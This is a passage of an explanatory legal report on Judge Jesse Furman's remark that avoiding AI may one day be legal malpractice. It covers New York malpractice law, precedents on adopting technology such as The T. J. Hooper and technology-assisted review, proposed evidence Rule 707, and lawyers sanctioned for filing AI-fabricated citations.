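# Judge Furman's remark that not using AI may become legal malpractice

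## What Judge Furman said, and the law behind it

On 13 January 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, told a New York State Bar Association panel that lawyers may one day commit legal malpractice by not using artificial intelligence (AI). A lawyer commits malpractice when careless work causes a client a loss, and the client can sue for money. Until then, most discussion of AI and malpractice had been about lawyers trusting the software too much, because some had filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Furman was making a tentative prediction, not deciding a case.

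### The remark

Bloomberg Law made the remark public the same day, in *NY Federal Judge Questions if Avoiding AI Could Be Malpractice* (Vilensky, 2026). Furman began with a claim he had heard, that employers risk malpractice "by relying too much on AI". He thought "there may come a point" when the reverse is true, and lawyers commit malpractice by failing to "incorporate AI" into their practice.

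He could also "imagine and foresee a day" when a lawyer's avoidance of AI leads to a fee dispute. Someone billed for "thousands of hours" might argue that the bill is unreasonable because the lawyer's tasks "could have been done in 30 seconds by an AI tool".

Furman called the risks of AI real, naming hallucinations (things an AI tool makes up), bias and confidentiality. But he thought they had led many people, "certainly a lot of judges", to wait and see what happens, or even to end up "sticking their heads in the sand". He expected the tools to become so powerful "that to not use them is itself a problem". He introduced this passage by telling the audience that the panel would discuss the risks, so it probably came early in the discussion, and the story may not present the points in the order they were made.

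Judge Furman said that a time "will" come when not using AI is a problem, but only that a time "may" come when it is malpractice. His firmer prediction is also the vaguer one, because slow and expensive work, for example, can be a problem without being malpractice. He gave no date for either prediction, and in the words Vilensky quoted, he didn't name a tool or a field of practice. That makes the forecast hard to judge, because a trial lawyer in a document-heavy fraud case and a solo practitioner drafting a simple will could reach his "point" many years apart.

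Barry Scheck, a criminal defense lawyer on the same panel, was more worried about the present. Scheck co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free people wrongly convicted of crimes. *Legal Experts To Gather in New York City* (Melnitsky, 2025), the bar association's announcement of the Annual Meeting that opened that day, lists him as a speaker. He wanted closer monitoring of AI as it spreads through the profession, and pointed to California prosecutors whose filed arguments for jailing a defendant allegedly contained AI errors. "This is serious business," he said, adding that lawyers in large practices were having to answer to disciplinary committees over such filings. He also wanted the profession to disclose which tools cause errors and how, as a scientist would after a failed procedure.

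Scheck and Furman could both be right, since Scheck was talking about lawyers who use AI badly now and Furman about lawyers who might refuse to use it later. If anything, Scheck's complaint is about a problem that has to be addressed before refusing to use AI could become malpractice, because it is hard to call a lawyer careless for avoiding a tool whose failures nobody has properly explained.

Within a day, Semafor's *New York judge flips the AI malpractice debate* (2026) quoted the central sentence from Bloomberg Law but presented Furman as encouraging the legal industry "to charge ahead with AI" or risk the consequences. In the quoted words, Furman described a possible future and did not tell lawyers to charge ahead. He criticized only those who had declined to engage at all, prominently including judges. Semafor also estimated that this future was "several years" off, but Furman had offered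 no timetable.

Furman's remark has no legal force. Judges make law, to the extent they do, by deciding cases, and he was not deciding one. Malpractice is also a matter of state law. A federal judge who hears a malpractice claim under New York law applies the standard set by New York's courts, and the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has the final say on that standard. Even a full written opinion by Furman would not bind another judge on his court. The remark does offer the view of an informed observer, and his other job is relevant here.

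### Furman and the evidence rules

Furman has been a judge since 2012 in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court for Manhattan, the Bronx and several counties to the north. He dealt with invented citations in a 2024 ruling in the case of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. He also chairs the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules on what evidence federal courts admit. Two days after the panel, he introduced himself as a judge and as the committee's chair at a public hearing on two proposals, one of them about AI, according to a transcript from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

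That proposal, Rule 707, was meant to close a gap. Under the existing Rule 702, a party who calls an expert witness must show that the expert's methods are reliable, but a party who offers a computer's conclusion without an expert may escape that test. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. The committee's August 2025 draft, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints, would have admitted such "machine-generated evidence" only if it met the Rule 702 tests. Simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, were exempt. The rule concerned what a jury may hear, not how lawyers do their research or write their briefs.

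Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) described the comments as mixed but helpful. A few commenters saw no problem yet to solve, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, thought courts were already facing one, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, worried about the effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. On 7 May the committee settled on a narrower draft, limited to artificial intelligence, that would require notice to the other side and ordinarily an expert. It decided not to put that draft out for comment yet.

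Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the delay left any form of the rule more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to hear from technologists and lawyers in the fall, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the purpose of that session was to decide, among other things, whether the rule is necessary. The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes the opening panel, on deepfakes, and mentions no decision on Rule 707. Bellin's abstract says the proposal did not survive public comment. That is a fair description of the August 2025 text, but the committee had kept a successor under study. It is unclear how long that study will continue, as Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching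 toward mothballing" the whole project.

The same week Judge Furman said lawyers might have to use AI, he heard testimony on a rule to keep unreliable AI output away from juries. The two are compatible, because a lawyer can check an AI draft before relying on it, while a jury cannot cross-examine a program. But the hearing makes it harder to read him as simply enthusiastic about AI.

### Generative AI and fabricated citations

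Furman said only "AI", but he almost certainly meant generative AI, because he spoke of hallucinations and of tasks that take seconds. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or other content in response to instructions. Legal publishers have built research assistants on the same technology. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* names two on the main research platforms, Lexis+ with Protégé and Westlaw with CoCounsel. Lawyers can use such tools to write database searches, identify possible claims and defenses, find the leading cases on a point and draft documents.

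A fabricated citation, which lawyers also call a hallucination, is a reference to a case or quotation that an AI tool has invented. A language model composes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, and American case citations have a very regular form: the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model can supply every part in the right order without a real case behind them. The result looks exactly like a genuine citation, so a reader has to look it up to tell the difference, and many lawyers have not done so. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* refers to a "nationwide epidemic" and to hundreds of court decisions that touch on the problem.

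### What a client has to prove in New York

A lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing has plainly done something wrong, but it usually isn't malpractice, or at least nobody has shown that it is. To win a malpractice suit in New York, a client must prove a lawyer-client relationship, a failure to use ordinary skill, causation and actual loss.

The lawyer-client relationship comes first because the lawyer's duty runs to the client. In *Estate of Schneider v. Finmann* (2010), the Court of Appeals let the representative of a dead client's estate sue the client's lawyer, but kept the general rule that outsiders cannot sue for a lawyer's carelessness unless there is fraud or some other special circumstance. An opponent who waited through months of needless manual work by the other side's lawyers would have no malpractice claim against them.

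In *Rudolf v. Shayne, Dachs, Stanisci, Corker & Sauer* (2007), the court said the client must also show that the lawyer fell short of the ordinary skill and knowledge that members of the profession commonly have. The main evidence of this standard of care is professional custom, meaning what lawyers in the field ordinarily do, and another lawyer usually has to testify to it as an expert. The standard leaves a good deal of room for judgment. In *Rosner v. Paley* (1985), the Court of Appeals held that a lawyer does not commit malpractice by choosing one of several reasonable courses of action.

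The client must then prove but-for causation, meaning that the result would have been better if the lawyer had not been careless. If the complaint is about a lost lawsuit, the client must show that they would have won it, so the malpractice court in effect has to try the old case inside the new one. Finally, the client must have suffered a real loss that a court can put a figure on.

*Rudolf* is a fair example of how the elements of a malpractice claim fit together. A car had hit the plaintiff, and at the trial of his injury claim his lawyers got the jury instruction on traffic law wrong. With new lawyers, he obtained a second trial and received a much larger sum. The Court of Appeals allowed him to recover from the first firm what he had spent correcting its mistake. He could show that his lawyers had erred, that correcting the error led to a better result, and how much the correction had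 cost.

Furman's forecast concerns only one of these requirements, the ordinary skill of the profession. Under *Rosner*, working without AI is not malpractice as long as it remains one of the reasonable ways to do the job. Furman predicted that one day it might not be. He said nothing about causation or loss, and a change in what counts as ordinary skill would not alter those requirements. For example, a lawyer who never uses AI might miss a precedent that an AI research assistant would have found in a minute. The client would still have no claim if the judge would have ruled the same way with that precedent in hand.

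### Discipline, sanctions and fee disputes

Lawyers can get into trouble over AI in three other ways, none of which requires the kind of loss to a client that malpractice does.

Discipline is how the legal profession enforces its own conduct rules. In New York, grievance committees investigate complaints, and a state appellate court can censure, suspend or disbar the lawyer. Discipline aims to protect the public, and the client does not ordinarily receive damages. The rule most relevant to technology is Rule 1.1, the duty of competence, which requires adequate legal knowledge and skill. Law360's *New York Court Censures Attorney For AI Misuse In Texas Federal Court* (2026) describes a typical case. A federal judge in Texas reprimanded a lawyer for errors in briefing attributed to AI, and in February 2026 a New York appellate court censured the same lawyer. This was reciprocal discipline,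 in which one jurisdiction acts on misconduct that another has already dealt with.

A sanction is a penalty that the court hearing a case imposes on a lawyer or party for misconduct in it. Five days before Furman's panel, a New York appellate court imposed sanctions in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Co. v. LeTennier*, where the defense kept citing nonexistent cases after being put on notice. Ferstendig (2026), in *New York State Law Digest*, described it as apparently the first time a New York State appellate court had sanctioned anyone for misusing AI. A court can impose sanctions whether or not the fake citations changed the outcome, because the offense is against the court and the opponent, who have to spend time looking for cases that do not exist.

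A fee dispute is about price, and the usual remedy is a smaller bill. Conduct rules and courts limit lawyers to a reasonable fee. Furman's own example is about fees, since the lawyer with the "thousands of hours" may have done the work perfectly and won the case but still charged too much. New York's arbitration program for disputes over lawyers' fees excludes malpractice claims. Semafor blurred this distinction by using the fee example to illustrate how avoiding AI could become "improper practice". An argument that a bill is too high can succeed long before anyone shows that working without AI is negligent, so Furman's forecast about fees could come true even if his forecast about malpractice does not.

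These proceedings can arise in the same case. Sawicki (2025), in *Atty Can't Win AI Misconduct Sanctions In Malpractice Case*, reported on a woman who was suing her former lawyer for malpractice in a New York federal court. The lawyer asked the judge to sanction her for allegedly misusing generative AI in the suit. The judge refused, finding that the lawyer had "vexatiously protracted" a case that was by then nearly ten years old. The client's alleged AI misuse bore on how she had conducted the lawsuit, which was a separate question from whether her former lawyer had been careless.

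### Why a broken conduct rule is not proof of malpractice

Malpractice is most easily confused with a breach of the duty of competence under Rule 1.1, because both concern whether a lawyer did the job well enough. The American Bar Association says in the introduction to its Model Rules, on which New York's are based, that a violation should not by itself give anyone a claim against the lawyer, or even create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty. It may, however, be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care. The drafters were partly concerned that opposing parties would use the conduct rules as weapons.

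A more basic reason is that a disciplinary committee can find a violation from the lawyer's conduct alone, while a malpractice court must also consider what happened to the client. A lawyer might file a brief with a fabricated citation, discover it the next morning, withdraw it with an apology and go on to win. The lawyer may well have broken the duty of competence, and the judge may impose a fine, but the client has no loss to sue over.

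The same would hold for a lawyer who refused to use AI. If New York's courts amended Rule 1.1 to require it, a client suing for malpractice could cite the rule as evidence of the standard of care, but would still have to prove that using AI would have changed the result.

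## How earlier technologies became part of a lawyer's duty, 1932 to 2022

Working without AI could become malpractice only if it stopped being one of the reasonable ways to do legal work. Other tools have moved at least partway from optional to expected, some much faster than others. Lawyers who argue about this usually start with a case about radios on tugboats.

### The tugs without working radios

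Learned Hand wrote the 1932 opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The case concerned two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, that were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, toward New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter, in fair weather at about midnight on 8 March 1928. By the next afternoon they were in a gale off Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow later sank with its cargo.

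A radio station at Arlington predicted increasing winds in its morning report, and four other tows took shelter at the breakwater that afternoon. At least three of their captains had received that report or a similar one. The evening report forecast worse weather, but the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed it because their radio sets were broken. The sets, which Hand called "partly a toy", belonged to the men on board, and the tug company neither supplied nor checked them.

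The company could say that most of its competitors did the same, and Hand agreed that there was no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, since only one line did so. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges a lot of protection. The court held the tugs responsible for only half the loss of the barges, which had themselves been leaky and badly equipped.

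Some tugs had radios and some did not, so Hand had no settled custom to overrule, although lawyers often quote that passage as if he did. He wrote that in such a case a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". The decision is therefore narrower than the famous sentence. It lets a court side with the early adopters when a trade is divided, and lawyers are more likely to be divided over AI than to refuse as a profession to use it.

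The case also had unusually good evidence of causation, because the four tows in the breakwater showed what a careful captain did with the forecast. A client suing a lawyer for not using AI would rarely have comparable evidence.

### Why professionals are different

Judges and jurors can weigh the price of a radio against the loss of a barge without maritime training. It is much harder for them to say how a surgeon should have operated or how a lawyer should have researched an appeal, so courts usually judge professionals by the custom of their profession, as New York's courts do with lawyers. In malpractice cases, then, the profession largely sets its own standard, which Hand refused to let tug owners do. A lawyer who works as most competent lawyers do is normally safe from liability, even if most competent lawyers have been slow to adopt new technology.

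The best-known exception is a medical case, *Helling v. Carey*, in which Hunter (1974) wrote the opinion for the Supreme Court of Washington State. Barbara Helling had consulted two eye doctors on and off for nine years, at first for nearsightedness and later for irritation from her contact lenses. When one of them finally measured the pressure in her eyes, in October 1968, she was 32, had glaucoma, and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

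Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because it affects only about one in 25,000 people of that age. Helling lost at trial and on her first appeal. The Supreme Court reversed and ruled that the doctors had been negligent, leaving a jury to decide only the damages. Hunter reasoned that the test was simple, fairly cheap and harmless, that it required no judgment, and that it would have caught a disease that does irreversible damage. He quoted Hand's passage about callings that lag behind.

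Three of the nine justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Justice Robert Utter, writing for them, thought it "illogical" for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when the doctors had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing strict liability (liability without fault) because the doctors could bear the loss better than the patient.

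Another objection to *Helling* is that it went well beyond the decision it relied on. Hunter applied that decision to a united profession, though Hand had dealt with a divided trade. Hunter also said little about the total cost of routine testing. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one with the disease, and as Utter noted, every high reading calls for further tests. Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*.

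Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that requires a patient to show that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning that others in the profession possessed. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), about a 54-year-old woman whose severe nearsightedness had doubled her risk of glaucoma, the same court held that *Helling*'s rule survived the statute, even though it looked like a return to professional custom. An earlier draft of the statute referred to the care that other doctors "practiced", but the legislators changed the word to "possessed", which can cover knowledge that doctors don't put into practice.

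A New York client arguing that the whole bar had been too slow to adopt AI would need a court willing to do what Washington's did. Even then, the comparison with the eye test would be difficult, because reading a pressure gauge takes no judgment, while a lawyer who gets a research answer from an AI tool still has to check it.

### From law books to search engines

Lawyers have their own leading case on failing to look something up, *Smith v. Lewis* (1975). Unlike most of the decisions about technology, it is a malpractice ruling. Justice Mosk wrote the opinion for the Supreme Court of California. Rosemary Smith had hired Jerome Lewis in 1967 to represent her in her divorce from a retired National Guard general. Lewis told her that the pensions belonged to her husband alone and left them out of the case, though they were the couple's only significant asset. When Lewis later tried to correct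 the omission, the divorce court ruled that he was too late.

Smith sued and a jury awarded her $100,000. Lewis argued on appeal that the law on pensions had been unsettled in 1967, and that a lawyer shouldn't be liable for guessing wrong about a doubtful question. Mosk agreed with the principle and said the court had to judge the advice by the law available when Lewis gave it. But the standard reference works of the time all indicated that pensions earned during a marriage generally belonged to both spouses, and Lewis had even claimed such pensions for other clients. The federal pension was a closer question, but Lewis was at fault for not doing reasonable research before deciding.

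Mosk wrote that a lawyer must know the plain and elementary principles of law and discover the other rules that "may readily be found by standard research techniques". In 1967 that meant using legal encyclopedias, treatises and printed case reports. The phrase isn't limited to printed sources, so the duty can grow as lawyers' ordinary methods change. If AI research became a standard technique, a California court could apply *Smith* to it without changing the rule.

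The decision also lets lawyers drop a weak argument for tactical reasons, but not out of ignorance. Mosk quoted another court: "There is nothing strategic or tactical about ignorance". By the same reasoning, a lawyer who tried an AI tool, found it unreliable for the task and did the research another way would be much easier to defend than one who had never looked at it.

Ten years later the court applied the idea even more strictly, in a case reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Court Upholds Client's Right to Sue Lawyer*. A lawyer named Mash had also failed to claim a share of a military pension for a divorcing client, and a later US Supreme Court decision suggested that he had been right. Justice Otto Kaus called this argument the "serendipity defense" and rejected it, because Mash had done too little research and had misread the one case he relied on. Justice Cruz Reynoso dissented,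 saying he knew of no other case in which a lawyer could be liable for correct advice.

By 2005 judges had started to ask why people hadn't searched online, but the best-known examples are not legal malpractice rulings. In *Munster v. Groce*, an Indiana plaintiff could not find the man he was suing. According to internetcases' *Even the courts know the Internet is the first place to turn*, the appeals court decided he had not looked hard enough. He had not searched public records or hired a tracing service. The judges searched Google for "Joe Groce Indiana" themselves and found a different address and an apparent obituary of Groce's mother, which listed relatives who might have known where he was.

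The court mentioned the Google search in a footnote, as an addition to other failures. The case was about whether the plaintiff had tried hard enough to notify Groce of the lawsuit, not whether any lawyer owed a client damages. A later adoption ruling, summarized by Indiana Courts (2010), cites *Munster* for the general rule that the search for the person being notified must be diligent. A few weeks after *Munster*, a federal judge in West Virginia went further in *Plemons v. Gale*, another case about notice, in which a woman had lost her house over roughly $3,000 in taxes and fees. internetcases' *Google and the reasonable person* says the judge equated a Google search with what a reasonable person would do to find her.

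The firmest duty to search came from the Supreme Court of Missouri in *Johnson v. McCullough* (2010). The underlying suit was a patient's malpractice claim against a doctor, but the ruling was not about malpractice. The patient's lawyer had asked the potential jurors whether they had ever been party to a lawsuit, and one juror, Mims, stayed silent. After a six-day trial, the jury found for the doctor in 40 minutes. The patient's lawyer looked Mims up on Case.net, the state courts' online database, only after the verdict, and found that she had been a defendant in several debt cases and a personal injury case.

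The court let the patient have a new trial because existing law had not required an earlier search. For future cases, it required a party who wants to complain later about a juror's undisclosed lawsuits to make reasonable efforts to search Case.net before trial. The judges acknowledged that the database had errors and was of limited use for common names, and they did not require searches of other systems, such as the federal courts' PACER. They also told trial judges to give lawyers time to search and, if necessary, the means.

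Here a court did require lawyers to use a particular technology, but only for a very small task. They had to search the courts' own database, which took little time and answered a specific question. Missouri later wrote the duty into Rule 69.025. In a case involving the railroad BNSF, Missouri courts confined the rule to litigation history and declined to extend it to a juror's silence about car accidents. A lawyer who skips the search may lose the client's chance of a new trial. The client could then sue for malpractice, but would still have to show that the second trial would have gone better.

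### The technology comment and New York's narrower version

These decisions left lawyers with scattered duties. In August 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA) sought a more general standard by amending Comment 8 to Model Rule 1.1, the duty of competence. Under that comment, lawyers were already expected to keep up with changes in the law and its practice. The ABA added that this includes "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". By mid-2016, according to Above the Law's *This Week In Legal Tech*, 21 states had adopted the duty.

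The comment is about keeping informed. A lawyer who studies a new tool and decides not to use it because the risks outweigh the benefits has still followed the comment. The comment therefore fits Furman's complaint about people with their heads in the sand better than it fits his prediction that not using AI will itself be a problem.

The early guidance mostly concerned electronic evidence. The State Bar of California advised in 2015 that almost any lawsuit might involve emails or other digital records, so a lawyer has to assess at the outset what issues they might raise. Above the Law explains that a lawyer who lacks the skill can learn it or bring in someone who has it, but cannot delegate the duty to supervise the work and protect the client's confidences. A Delaware lawyer who had violated his duties to produce evidence told the court that he was "not computer literate". The court replied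 that "Professed technological incompetence is not an excuse for discovery misconduct". Again, the lawyer was faulted for mishandling technology that the case already involved, not for failing to adopt something new.

Some clients expected more technological skill from lawyers than the ethics rules required. *Taking on the Ethical Obligation of Technology Competency in the Academy* (De Perio Wittman and Brown, 2023) describes an audit that Casey Flaherty, then a lawyer at Kia Motors, gave to outside law firms that wanted the company's business. He found that their lawyers lacked basic technology skills and that Kia was paying for the time this wasted. He expected the firms to cut their fees until they could pass the audit.

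New York adopted its own version of the comment in 2015, and it is noticeably narrower than the ABA's.

| Subject | ABA comment 8 (2012) | New York comment 8 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "changes in the law and its practice" | "changes in substantive and procedural law relevant to the lawyer's practice" |
| Technology | benefits and risks of "relevant technology" | benefits and risks of "technology the lawyer uses to provide services to clients", or to "store or transmit confidential information" |

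Under the ABA's wording, a technology can be relevant to a lawyer who has never used it. New York's wording covers only technology the lawyer already uses, so on a literal reading, this comment gives a New York lawyer who uses no AI no duty to learn about it. As the first row shows, New York also left out the ABA's reference to changes in the practice of law, as opposed to the law itself, so that phrase can't create the duty either.

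The gap is smaller than it looks because the main research platforms now include AI, so a lawyer may be using it without having sought it out. Rule 1.1 also requires competence regardless of what the comment leaves out. The comment has less authority than the rule because New York's courts adopted the rules of conduct but not the bar association's comments.

The wording may also have changed since 2015. On 27 June 2026 the association's House of Delegates approved a *Report and Recommendations* from its Committee on Standards of Attorney Conduct, which proposes changes to the rules and comments. Anyone relying on the 2015 text would need to check it against that report. In 2015 the text gave very little support to the idea that New York lawyers must adopt new tools.

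### Software that sorts documents

The closest precedent for Furman's prediction is technology-assisted review (TAR), because it used an earlier kind of AI and a judge on Furman's court made a very similar prediction about it.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side producing the documents must first find them, and a large company may have millions of emails. Lawyers used to read everything, or search for keywords and read the results. With technology-assisted review (TAR), they train software on examples of what they are looking for, and it ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance.

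Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan who handled pretrial disputes, explained the process in a sex discrimination case against an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, described a collection of about three million emails. MSL's lawyers would work through it roughly as follows:

1. Senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and mark each one relevant or not. They add emails found by keyword searches and other means. This is the seed set.
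2. The software identifies features that the relevant emails share and gives every other email a score from 0 to 100.
3. The lawyers read at least 500 more emails, the software adjusts its scores to match their decisions, and they repeat this for seven rounds, or more if the results have not settled down.
4. They read another random sample of 2,399, this time from the emails the software has rejected, to see what it missed.

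The number 2,399 comes from a standard formula. To estimate a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence, the sample must contain about 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401, documents, and a small correction for a collection of three million brings that down to 2,399. The size of the collection hardly affects the sample size, so the method takes little work even for large collections. But if the lawyers found nothing relevant in the final sample, they could still be only about 95% confident that no more than one in 800 of the rejected emails was relevant. Among nearly three million emails, that could be more than 3,000.

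Reviewers measure success by recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, so poor recall means missing evidence. Precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant, so poor precision means paying lawyers to read irrelevant documents. If a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and a review picks out 1,600 documents, of which 800 are relevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 50%.

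Keyword searching had a poor record of finding relevant documents. Peck cited a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron gave experienced lawyers and paralegals 40,000 documents about a San Francisco-area train accident and asked them to find at least 75% of those relevant to each of 51 requests. The searchers thought they had succeeded, but on average they had found only 20%.

A 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot found two computer systems at least as accurate as human reviewers, although many lawyers had assumed that reading everything by hand was the safest method. The study compared the decisions of the systems and of new teams of reviewers with those of an earlier human review. This was a modest test, because it measured agreement with the first reviewers, who could themselves have been wrong. Human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70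 to 75% of the time.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), the study that lawyers cited most, came a year later. It used data from a 2009 government-sponsored research exercise in which teams searched a common collection of documents. Grossman and Cormack compared the results of two teams using TAR with those the exercise's official assessors would have achieved by reading every document. They estimated average recall at about 77% for the TAR teams and 59% for manual review, and average precision at about 85% against 32%. With TAR, people had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

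That is strong evidence that good TAR can beat ordinary manual review, but not that all TAR does. The two teams were among the best in the exercise, and one came from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack taught. Grossman and Cormack warned that not all technology-assisted reviews "are created equal". Ten years later, in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, Grossman (2021) noted that no recognized body had yet set standards for TAR or begun to certify products, so lawyers had no official list of tools to choose from.

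### From permission to the edge of obligation

*Da Silva Moore* appears to have been the first decision to approve TAR. Peck noted that many lawyers had been waiting for a judge to approve it, and told them they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". He added that the parties had already agreed to use TAR and disagreed only about how. He also refused to let MSL limit its production in advance to the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000 to review, because nobody yet knew how much relevant material would fall below the cutoff.

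Within three years, it was settled that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents. Peck (2015) called this "black letter law" in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* He added that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, since lawyers would avoid the software if they had to spend the savings defending it.

Peck knew of two cases in which a party had asked the court to force its opponent to use TAR, and both requests had failed. In each case the opponent had already spent more than $1 million on another method, so it was unclear what a court would do if the request came early. A Delaware judge had once told both sides in a dispute over the Hooters restaurant chain to use TAR or explain why they shouldn't, though neither had asked for such an order. The judge later let the plaintiff opt out because it had too few documents for TAR to save much money.

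The early request came in 2016, when Pauline Hyles, a New York City employee who said she had been demoted because of discrimination, wanted the City to search its files with technology-assisted review (TAR). The City preferred keywords. It objected to the cost of TAR and doubted that the two sides could cooperate on training the software. Its salaried lawyers would also be doing the review, so faster work would save it less than it would save a client paying by the hour.

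Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, agreed with Hyles that TAR was in general cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword searching. He would have liked the City to use it, but he refused to order it. He relied on the principle that the party producing documents is best placed to choose how to find them. That principle comes from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidelines on electronic evidence many judges follow. The law required a reasonable and proportionate search, not the best one. If the results proved inadequate, the City might have to search again.

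Peck wrote that there might come a time when TAR was "so widely used that it might be unreasonable for a party to decline" it, but he added, "We are not there yet."

Furman's "there may come a point" is strikingly similar, but Furman was talking about a client's rights and Peck about an opponent's. Peck's refusal therefore doesn't settle whether the City could have complained if its lawyers had run up a needless bill or missed a document that would have won the case. It does show how far a judge can go in praising a tool without requiring anyone to use it. (A commentator on ComplexDiscovery thought an English court would have made the order.)

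Peck's prediction had not come true by 2022. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022) applied *Hyles*, decided six years earlier, to parties that did choose TAR. Their opponents were demanding to be involved in how they ran it, and some parties were put off using it altogether. If the producing party is entitled to choose its own method, the principle that let the City refuse TAR could also help another party use it without interference.

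Courts did begin to warn that a party refusing TAR might have to bear the extra cost. In *In re Mercedes-Benz Emissions Litigation* (2020), a court-appointed special master in New Jersey followed *Hyles* and declined to make Mercedes use TAR. But he warned the company that it should not expect much sympathy if it later complained about the cost of discovery, because it had rejected a method widely accepted as cheaper and better.

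## Fabricated citations and the first bar guidance, from 2023

Many lawyers hesitated to use technology-assisted review (TAR) despite studies of its accuracy and a judge's approval. Generative AI, by contrast, reached them as a free website when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By 1 March 2023, a New York lawyer had filed a court paper full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

The public record was likely to show AI's failures in legal work more than its successes. When a lawyer files a fabricated citation, the opponent has good reason to expose it, the judge may write an opinion about it, and reporters read the opinion. When the same software saves a lawyer three hours on a memo, people outside the office rarely hear about it. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, noted that most published decisions involving generative AI concerned lawyers' misuse of it. Those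 decisions are good evidence of how AI fails in legal work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it helps.

### The passenger's lawyers

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practiced in state court and was not admitted to practice in the federal court. He researched and wrote the response, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without reading any of the cases it cited.

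Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. As Castel recounted in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz had failed to find the full text of one case but believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". The lawyers then filed the excerpts they had, including one whose legal analysis Castel described as "gibberish".

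The excerpts had also come from ChatGPT, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin. In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The penalty was mainly for what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning. LoDuca had falsely told the court he was on vacation to get more time, and neither man began to tell the truth until late May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April. He also wrote, early in the opinion, that getting help from a reliable AI tool is not "inherently improper", but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

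Castel listed several harms of fake opinions, including that a client may be deprived of arguments based on real ones. This probably didn't happen to Mata, since Castel dismissed his claim as too late in a separate ruling the same day.

### Furman's own case

Five months later, the problem came before Judge Furman in the case of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. Cohen had pleaded guilty to tax evasion, lying to banks and Congress, and campaign finance violations. In 2018 another judge sentenced him to three years in prison followed by three years of monitoring, known as supervised release. Furman took over the case when that judge died. He had already refused three times to end the supervision early when Cohen's lawyer, David Schwartz (no connection to the lawyer in *Mata*), asked again on 29 November 2023.

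Schwartz described three decisions in which judges had ended someone's supervision early and the Second Circuit had supposedly affirmed. Furman (2024) wrote in *United States v. Cohen* that the "cases do not exist". The prosecutors had opposed the motion without noticing this. E. Danya Perry, a lawyer who joined Cohen's side after the prosecutors had responded, did notice and disclosed in a footnote that she had been "unable to verify" the citations. On 12 December Furman ordered Schwartz to explain where they had come from, what part Cohen had played, and why the court should not sanction him.

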